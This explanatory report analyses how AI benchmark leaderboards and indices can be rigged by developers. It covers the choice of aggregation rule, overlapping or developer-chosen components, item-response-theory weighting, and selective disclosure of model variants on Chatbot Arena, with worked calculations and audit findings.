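The MMLU percentages are based on only 22 models, so 5% is a single model. That must be the one already in first place, since it needs no training to get there. Training on five subjects would therefore bring no other model to the top under pairwise majority or mean win rate, but it would bring two others there under the arithmetic mean. These shares are uncertain as estimates for other models because the 22 come from few developers. The 95% interval for the arithmetic mean's share runs from 0 to 32%.

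Models near the top are a greater concern than typical ones, since a developer far down the list has little hope of first place by any route. Among the quarter of models with the highest mean scores, the median number of MMLU subjects needed to reach first place is 6.5 under the arithmetic mean, 9.5 under the median, 18 under pairwise majority and 21 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding numbers are 9, 10, 12 and 18 tasks. Mean win rate is still the hardest to rig by this measure, but its advantage over pairwise majority on MMLU is only 3 subjects, compared with 15.5 for typical models. For the models closest to the top of BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority is harder to rig than mean win rate. Five tasks are enough for about 22 models to reach first place under mean win rate, but for only 15 under pairwise majority.

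Under mean win rate, the number of tasks needed to rig a ranking depends on which other models are listed, and Hugging Face's leaderboard contains many near-copies of the same models. The paper therefore repeated the calculation with only the best model from each of 718 accounts. The median number of tasks fell from 22 to 21 under mean win rate and stayed the same under the other three methods.

### What the calculation assumes

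The formulas are proved and the scores are real, but the training in these experiments is hypothetical. The assumptions mostly favor the developer: every component it trains on reaches a perfect score, its other scores don't fall, and no rival responds. What happens when all developers train for the index is a separate question. In practice, training on leaked test items may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

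The model makes rigging harder for the developer by assuming that training on one component never helps on another. MMLU's 57 subjects are all multiple-choice tests in the same format, so practice in that format could raise dozens of scores together, and rigging that requires 44.5 subjects in the model might take a single training run. In the audit by Haupt and colleagues, fine-tuning on mathematics problems improved an answer about public relations, which gives some reason to expect this.

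The calculation also counts how many components a developer must improve, but not by how much, and taking size into account can reverse the ranking of the rules. In the five-component example, the target needs a total gain of 0.68 under the arithmetic mean. Under the median or pairwise majority, it needs only 0.02 on each of three components, or 0.06 in total. Under mean win rate, it can tie for first place by getting just past 0.80 on three components and reaching 0.79 on a fourth, a total gain of a little more than 0.07. If difficulty is measured by the total gain required, the mean is by far the hardest of the four rules to rig here.

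*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* does not limit the size of gains, which it leaves to future work, but one of its extra analyses supports the same conclusion. It divides each rigging cost by a measure of how much useful improvement is available to the target. After this adjustment, the arithmetic mean scores 0.57 on MMLU and 0.81 on BIG-Bench Hard. This puts it above the median and pairwise majority on both (0.45 to 0.51) and brings it closer to mean win rate (0.90 and 0.92). The arithmetic mean's low raw cost thus comes partly from a few components on which the target could improve a lot.

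Mean win rate protects well against a developer who can get perfect scores on a few tests, for instance by using leaked questions, but much less against one who can gain two or three points on every test by training the model on the test format.

### The price of mean win rate

Another drawback of mean win rate is that adding a model can change the order of the models already listed. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine components and three models, here called A, B and C.

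| Number of components | Ranking of three models | Ranking after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

With three models, A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7, so A and B share first place. After D joins, B has 19 wins and A has 16. B now leads alone, although the scores of A, B and C haven't changed and D is not the best model on any component. D ranks between B and A on the three components where B beats A, so only B gains wins there. On the other six, D ranks below both, so each gains one win per component. A developer who is allowed to enter extra models could look for one that has this effect.

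Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, because a comparison between A and B involves no other model. But it can fail to pick a winner. In the same example, A beats B on six of the nine components, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so the majorities form a cycle and no model comes first.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some such trouble is unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for leaderboards that use only the rankings on each component and not the scores. With three or more models, no rule can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

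- It works for every possible combination of component rankings.
- If every component ranks A above B, so does the leaderboard.
- No single component determines the result by itself.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the components rank those two.

Mean win rate breaks the last condition. Pairwise majority meets the last three but can't always produce a ranking. The theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic mean because the mean uses the size of the scores. With the mean, a new entrant never changes the order of two existing models, but a point on one component counts the same as a point on any other. If scores vary widely on one component and little on the rest, that component can decide the ranking almost alone.

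*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often these problems arise in HELM's MMLU results. Here the voters are metrics such as accuracy, answering time and output length, and each subject is a separate election. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by average position. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a model could cause this kind of reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects, and 51 subjects had at least one circular majority.

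Circles are much rarer in ordinary comparisons than in these counts, which come from deliberate searches for problem cases. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of about 200,000 combinations of subject, metrics and models, mostly with three to five models each, compared with 67% for random rankings. It was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

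The theory explains the difference, because Arrow's result requires a rule to cope with every combination of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues test for three patterns that make circles impossible (two of them only with an odd number of voters):

- The models can be lined up, say from small to large, so that each metric has one best point on the line and models do worse the further they are from it.
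- Any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric puts one whole group above the other, though metrics may disagree on which.
- Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

An operator can check for these patterns before choosing pairwise majority. Even if all three are absent, the majorities may still give a consistent ranking, or at least a winner that beats every other model. On OpenML, another collection of benchmark results, only 4 of 80 datasets showed one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had such a winner. The rigging study also found one on both of its leaderboards, so circles would not have prevented either from having a first place.

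### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt found that adding more varied components makes these problems worse. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its component rankings disagree, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random. They also measured its sensitivity, which is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that don't reorder the models on any component.

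The researchers tested the sensitivity of leaderboards that use rankings by adding other models. On HELM's accuracy leaderboard, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then added models from the remaining four fifths, and the order within the top fifth changed substantially. For leaderboards that average scores, they mixed random labels into some of the tasks. Random labels shrink the differences between models on a task without changing their expected order, which is much the same as giving the task less weight. So for an index that uses a mean, sensitivity to this change largely reflects how much the ranking depends on the weights.

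Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use rankings, greater diversity went with greater sensitivity. None had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two useless extremes: a single task copied many times (perfectly stable, no diversity) and a set of random rankings (fully diverse, very unstable). The sensitivity figures describe the largest change the researchers' search could find. Everyday changes would usually do less harm, but a developer trying to exploit the rules would also look for the largest change.

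The aggregation rule hardly matters when an index's components agree on which model is best, but when they disagree, no model is simply the best and the rule decides which one ranks first. Varied components therefore give readers more information about the models, but they also give developers more to gain from exploiting how the scores are combined.

### HELM's return to the mean

HELM has ranked models both by mean win rate and by average score. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose mean win rate for *HELM Lite* because the tests used different metrics, such as exact matches for multiple-choice questions and word overlap for translations, and they considered an average of such numbers "dubious semantically". Mean win rate avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the models on each test. *HELM Lite* acknowledges that a model's mean win rate can't be interpreted without knowing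 which other models are in the comparison.

In March 2025 a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, the leaderboard's operators said they switched because mean win rate depends on the set of models being compared and reacts strongly to small differences in component scores. In the five-component example, raising the target's score on one component from 0.78 to 0.81 raises its mean score by 0.006 but its mean win rate by 0.13, because it overtakes both rivals on that component.

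HELM's operators did not give resistance to rigging as a reason for switching rules. Judged by the count of components, they moved from the most resistant of the four rules to one of the least. Their concern about small differences is still relevant to rigging, because developers have more reason to seek tiny gains when those gains can change the ranking. Both of the operators' reasons seem sound for a leaderboard whose readers want a number that keeps its meaning when new models arrive, but they would be less convincing if leaked test items were the main threat.

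HELM has kept the mean since then. Stanford CRFM, the center behind HELM, published an Arabic-language leaderboard in December 2025 that also reports mean scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, so the rule is unlikely to change again.

### When one task outweighs hundreds

Switching from an arithmetic mean to a harmonic mean doesn't make the five-component example harder to rig. A designer might switch because the lowest values dominate a harmonic mean, so strong results make up less for weak ones. But training on the target's one weak component raises its harmonic mean from 0.49 to 0.82, ahead of the leader's 0.80.

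A benchmark for coding agents shows how far the effect can go. SWE-fficiency gives agents 498 tasks in which they have to make real software run faster. Its task score is the speedup that the agent achieved divided by the speedup from a human expert's reference solution, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The benchmark then combines the task scores $s_i$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(s_i,\ 0.001)}$$

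where $N$ is the number of tasks. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator. A task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, which is more than the other 497 tasks together if the agent matches the expert on all of them. One such failure would cut an otherwise perfect score from 1 to 0.33. Exceptional results earn little in return, since a task on which the agent is ten times as fast as the expert lowers the denominator by only 0.9.

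Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited the scores of eight agents, each built on a different model. Each agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator of its score. For the first-place agent, which was built on Claude Opus 4.5 and scored 0.225, a single task made up 33.6%. These figures imply that even the seventh-place agent, which scored 0.102, would have overtaken the leader by matching the expert on its ten worst tasks, which are 2% of the benchmark.

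A developer could also work out in advance which tasks those are likely to be. A failed attempt is scored as if the program still ran at its original speed, so the task score is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. Each failure therefore adds the expert's speedup to the denominator, which is 2 if the expert doubled the speed and 700 if the expert made the program 700 times faster. A developer trying to exploit this would practise the tasks with the largest expert speedups. The audit describes how the rule treats real submissions and doesn't accuse any developer of exploiting it.

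GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, counts only whether the agent produced a correct solution at least as fast as the expert's. Each task is worth 0.98 points, with no partial credit. The same eight agents appear on both leaderboards, and the official rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 possible pairs. GPT-5, for example, is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the disagreements fell to 6. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the difference, and the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

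Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to penalise severe failures, but they object to the size of the penalty. To test its effect, they raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight agents changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first place to third, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which had both already matched or beaten the expert on a typical task.

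## What happens when components overlap or are chosen by interested parties?

An ability gains extra weight in an index when more than one component measures it. Suppose an index gives six components equal weight, and two of them measure almost the same ability. That ability then determines a third of the score, and every other ability determines a sixth, although the operator never decided to favor it. A developer that improves it by 6 points gains 2 index points, compared with 1 for the same improvement in any other ability.

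Published weights can hide this kind of overlap. In the Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) counts toward coding and Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) toward science, but both consist of command-line tasks graded by automatic tests. Skill at these tasks therefore affects at least a quarter of the index, although the index has no category for it.

### Six scores that behave like two

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured the overlap between benchmarks in the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six of them. Across 4,576 models, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. In seven subgroups, such as Llama models or models of similar size, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97.

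They also estimated how many separate signals the six scores contain. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation between models that lies along the $i$-th independent direction, the *effective dimensionality* is

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of independent directions among the components equals 6 if six directions matter equally, and 1 if every component ranks the models the same way. The leaderboard's value is 1.7, because a single direction accounts for 76% of the variation. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the value by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other component.

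A component that adds little information can still affect which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and a variant of Qwen2.5-72B moved into first. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models further down moved by more than 100 places.

They then kept all six components and drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The leader changed in 12% of the draws when the weights were close to equal, 19% when they varied moderately, and 38% when they were much more uneven. In the moderate case, each weight averaged a sixth and typically strayed from it by about 7 percentage points. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, so a reader who wanted a model for mathematics would have had hundreds of better choices. This ranking doesn't indicate an error, because it is still in the top tenth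 and an average is supposed to reward all-round models.

Sha and Zhao report that the choice of components in the index mattered more than their weights. The best set of four components had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, compared with 0.76 for the worst set. The best set contains both BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, probably because the full ranking counts their common signal twice.

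A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same ability. Large models do better than small ones at nearly everything, so most scores rise together when a leaderboard includes both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found median correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.8 between pairs of benchmarks within and across subject categories. The mix of models can even change the sign of a correlation. MATH and MuSR, a reasoning test, correlate at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard but at −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models that Sha and Zhao examined separately.

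A correlation between two tests' scores across models does not show that training for one test raises scores on the other. A developer that trains a model on the format of BIG-Bench Hard might gain nothing on MMLU-Pro. The overlap helps a developer that improves the ability both tests measure, or finds a trick that works on both.

### An index without published weights

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines 59 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models. Most models have results on only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average would favor those that took the easy ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

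$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, also called discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Two components, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

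A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the available scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model needs at least four scores that fall between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing.

Nobody sets weights in this index, but the fit produces them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with a least-squares fit, which (apart from a small correction that keeps the estimates moderate) minimizes

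$$\sum_{(m,b)} \left(s_{mb} - \text{score}(m,b)\right)^2$$

over all observed scores $s_{mb}$. Near 50%, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated ability grows with the square of its slope. With the slopes above, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML.

The sum has one term for each benchmark entry, regardless of how many questions the entry contains. If an operator splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, each model that took it gets two terms instead of one, even though its answers are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially the same as doubling the benchmark's weight.

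Suppose a model is scored on three benchmarks with equal slopes, and its scores individually imply abilities of 140, 140 and 152. Its estimate is about 144. If the third benchmark is split into two entries that each imply 152, the estimate rises to 146. These figures assume fixed difficulties and slopes and scores near 50%. The effect can be considerable because models have few scores, about seven each in the original data (1,324 scores for 179 models). Splitting one of seven equally influential benchmarks in two raises its share of the influence from 14% to 25%.

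Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit that also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. This should reduce the effect of splitting a benchmark when the effect comes from chance, because each half has fewer questions and is therefore noisier and counts for less. It helps little when a model is unusually good at the type of question in the benchmark, because the model then beats expectations on both halves and the fit counts this as two independent pieces of evidence.

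The current list has several related entries, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or the two difficulty levels of the mathematics test FrontierMath. These are less arbitrary than a test split in half, because the harder version distinguishes between models for which the easier one has become too easy. Epoch AI also avoids double counting the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath. If a model has results for both, only the corrected one counts, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

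### Making copies share their weight

An operator can make similar components share weight. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) treat components as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. Every location within a distance $r$ of at least one component counts as one unit, split equally among the components within that distance. A component's weight is its share of all the units.

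In an index with a coding test at position 0 on a line and a physics test at position 5, with $r = 1$, each test collects votes from a stretch of length 2, so each has a weight of 50%. A model that scores 80 in coding and 50 in physics gets 65. If someone adds a second coding test at position 0.1 and the model also scores 80 on it, an equal-weight average rises to 70. Under the voting rule, the two coding tests together cover a stretch of 2.1 and the physics test still covers 2, so the weights are 25.6% for each coding test and 48.8% for physics, and the model's score rises only to 65.4.

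Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that, in ordinary (Euclidean) space, the rule gives every component some weight and gives near-copies nearly equal weights. They also prove that adding a near-copy has almost no effect on components more than $2r$ away. This last property matters most against manipulation, because it prevents someone from reducing the physics test's weight by adding many coding tests.

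The result doesn't carry over fully to every way of measuring similarity. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) study networks in which a link marks two elements as close. They prove that for any rule that meets their definition of clone-robustness, there is some network where removing one element lowers another's weight. In such a network, adding a component can raise the weight of an existing one, which an interested party could try to exploit. The proof doesn't show that real indices resemble these networks.

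Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use a simpler formula. A language model turns each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the distance $d_{ij}$ between two lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1. A benchmark's weight is the inverse of how crowded its surroundings are:

$$k_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2h^2)}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j k_{ij}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1/\rho_i}{\sum_j 1/\rho_j}$$

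Here $h$ sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. If the two coding tests have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the physics test, each coding test has a crowding of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the physics test has a crowding of 1. The weights are then 25.6%, 25.6% and 48.7%, almost the same as under the voting rule.

Lin and Lin tested these weights on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Their ranking fits a curve for each benchmark, much as Epoch AI's does, and the weights determine how much each benchmark counts in the fit. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and recomputed the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with inverse-density weights. The latter figure rose to 0.96 when the copies had reworded descriptions. Even with inverse-density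 weights, one model moved by 44 places after exact copies were added.

The advantage disappears when few models have results on the copies:

| Share of the models with the original score that also have the copies | Mean movement, equal weights | Mean movement, inverse-density weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 places | 0.63 places |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

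This happens because the original test and its four copies each get a fifth of the weight the original used to have. For a model with all five scores, that ability still counts in full. For a model with only the original score, it counts a fifth as much, so the model's other results count for too much.

This is a practical problem, because developers report results on different benchmarks. Lin and Lin paired each benchmark with the one whose description was most similar, and in the median pair only 36% of the models with results on one also had results on the other. To solve this, they compute the crowding separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has results for. At 25% coverage, this cuts the average movement to 0.15 places. They also tried a clone-robust rule by Berriaud and colleagues, which did best when every model had results on every copy and kept a small average advantage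 at 25% coverage.

Sharing weight did not noticeably improve the rankings' predictions of results on benchmarks left out of the fit, so the reason to use it is protection against copies. The formula relies on descriptions and is tuned to catch near-identical entries, so it would probably treat BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro as separate tests even though their scores have a correlation of 0.96. An operator could measure similarity from scores instead, but then the weights would depend on which models are on the leaderboard.

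Some overlapping components are worth keeping. In simulations by Lin and Lin, new, independent measurements of the same ability reduced the error when the ability's total weight stayed fixed, while exact copies did not improve accuracy. Overlap can also reduce the benefit of narrow training. If coding counts for 20% of the index and a single test measures it, a developer that trains for that test's format benefits across the full 20%. If two tests with different formats count for 10% each, the same training affects only 10% of the index.

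### The incentive to choose the components

Someone has to decide which tests enter an index, and developers have an interest in the decision. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add this influence to an economic model of benchmarks. A firm $i$ can spend effort $\ell_i$ on changing the weight of item $j$ from $\omega_j^0$ to

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda\, \ell_i\, a_{ij}$$

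where $a_{ij}$ indicates whether the item favors the firm and $\lambda$ measures how open the design process is to influence. The firm's payoff is its reward from the score, minus the cost of developing and tuning its model and the cost of exerting influence. Esposito and Zhang conclude that firms have more reason to seek influence when scores have larger consequences and when designers are easier to sway. They think that firms are more likely to influence which items enter a benchmark than to alter numerical weights, and the formula covers this too, since leaving an item out means giving it a weight of zero.

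The model does not spell out how a changed weight raises the firm's score, but for a weighted mean the calculation is short. If a new component gets weight $v$ and the old ones shrink in proportion, a developer's lead over a rival becomes

$$L_{\text{new}} = (1-v)\,L_{\text{old}} + v\,g$$

where $g$ is its lead on the new component. Two developers that were level end up 2 points apart if one leads by 10 points on a new component worth 20%.

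Developers' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the scores their formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding another coding test would therefore tend to help Anthropic, while adding another image test would tend to help Google.

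A developer may be able to get its own test onto a leaderboard without lobbying anyone. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists wide use among the qualities it looks for in a benchmark, along with diversity, economic value and room for improvement. A company that publishes a test and reports results on it at every launch can help make it widely used. Good tests also spread this way, so an operator can't treat popularity as a sign of manipulation.

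### What the makers gained

The clearest example of a major index using a test made by an AI developer is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis adapted it as GDPval-AA and, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported, added it to version 4.0 of its index. In version 4.1, from June 2026, GDPval-AA had a weight of 20%, more than any other component.

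The results show no sign that OpenAI benefited from the use of its own dataset in GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis reported GDPval-AA ratings of 1818 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time, 1638 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1531 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 scored 56 points on the whole index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. If version 4.1 converted ratings in the same way as the current index does for AA-Briefcase, the gap of 107 rating points between these two models was worth 1.07 index points. In that case, they would have been about level without GDPval-AA, and OpenAI might have shared first place among available models.

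GDPval-AA is no longer part of the index, but Artificial Analysis still runs it. The top 15 entries on the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* come from six developers. Nine are from Anthropic and none are from OpenAI.

OpenAI also produced SWE-bench Verified, the component of Epoch AI's index on which Claude models did better than predicted. Google DeepMind funded the research by Ho and colleagues and employs two of the five authors, but the resulting ranking put an OpenAI model first.

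These cases don't rule out that makers benefit from their own tests. OpenAI might have ranked even lower on similar tests made by someone else. Finding out would require comparing each maker's rank on its own test with its rank on independent tests of the same work, and none of these cases includes that comparison.

GDPval may also give its developer little advantage, because its tasks are public, so rivals can practise on them too, and Artificial Analysis does the grading. In version 4.0 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and version 4.1 introduced a rotating panel of models. The choice of judge could itself favour some developers, because a model may be biased towards answers from its own family. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges for AA-Briefcase to reduce this bias.

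Companies outside the group of leading model developers also supply components. In the current Artificial Analysis index, FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin; AutomationBench comes from the automation company Zapier; and GDP.pdf comes from the data company Surge AI. These three tests make up 25% of the index. A popular test could bring these companies attention or customers even if they have no model near the top, but there is no evidence that any of them shaped its test for that purpose.

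Private access to a test gives a developer a more direct advantage than having made the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the test's mathematics problems. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI advertised a score of 25.2% for its o3 model, against a previous best of 2.0%. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed reportedly didn't know of OpenAI's role. An Epoch AI statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a verbal agreement not to train on the material.

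None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, since a much better model would also produce a jump in the score. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that had memorized the old solutions would tend to repeat their mistakes, so Epoch AI could check for this by comparing how often OpenAI's models and their rivals give the wrong answers from the old answer key.

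## What can a developer gain by choosing which results count?

A developer that can't choose a leaderboard's tests may still be able to choose which of its own results appear. In *selective disclosure*, a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the favorable results. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which isn't an index because it has only one kind of test, people's votes. Its entry rules raise the same problems as those of an index, though, and most of the arithmetic applies to both.

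### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. A plain average of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The leaderboard therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from contests between pairs. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

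$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings:

$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%.

The ratings are estimates, and their errors shrink slowly as votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows that after $n$ votes in contests between equally strong models, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

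### Twenty-seven unreleased models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed audit of Chatbot Arena's entry rules. Several of its researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few battles. They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 providers.

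The published records leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025, asking each model who it was. The answers from 27 unreleased models pointed to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. Answers from another ten pointed to Google, and from seven to Amazon. The researchers found 16 more models from Meta on a separate vision leaderboard.

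These counts are approximate. For two of Meta's 27 models, the attribution rests on a single answer, and the answers from another 14 models never identified a maker. Such answers can also be wrong, since some of the leaderboard operator's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The period included the run-up to a Meta launch, so other companies may test as many variants before their own launches. But the operator, then called LMArena, did not dispute the number in its published reply.

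Developers did not have to publish the results of these tests. They could withdraw a variant and release another, and the public never saw the withdrawn variant's score.

### Who gets the battles and the data

Developers also received very different amounts of data from the leaderboard's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, got 29.7% between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement comes from how models are labeled, since the researchers' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings their total to nearly 39%.

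Several rules contributed to the differences:

- **Sampling.** On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles. The highest figure for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. The daily samples were small, with only 100 battles behind the OpenAI figure. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve the user experience.
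- **Hosting.** A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it. Developers whose models ran on other companies' servers often had only public data, or could request 20% of the data involving their models.
- **Private variants.** Each variant collects prompts too. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- **Retirement.** LMArena listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 averaged ten battles or fewer between early March and late April 2025. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones.

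Retiring a model can also distort the ratings, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, the second of which became common halfway through. When they retired one model before that point, the final ranking changed because that model's rating mostly reflected its performance on the first kind.

More data helps because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

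| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 200 points. The MMLU scores didn't improve, which suggests that the training helped mainly with Arena-style prompts.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result can't establish anything certain about live votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live rankings. That correlation was measured across different models, so it doesn't show that training that raises one score raises the other by as much. The other training data focused on instructions, languages, mathematics and code, so almost any conversational data might have helped. The experiment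 is good evidence that Arena data is useful to developers, but it doesn't strongly support a gain of 200 points.

### The luckiest of N equal variants

Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally good variants. Each gets the score $\mu + \varepsilon_k$, where $\mu$ is the true rating and the error $\varepsilon_k$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one error stays below $x$ standard deviations, the chance that all $N$ do is $\Phi(x)^N$. The derivative of this is the probability density of the largest error, which gives an expected best score of

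$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $N$ draws. Half of this distance is $c_N$, so $c_{10}$ is 1.54. For 27 variants, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, $c_N \approx (0.2069\,\ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$, gives 2.00.

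| Equal variants tested | $c_N$ | Expected gain at 1,000 votes each | Expected gain at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. A 13-point lead means winning 52% of contests instead of 50%, which is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

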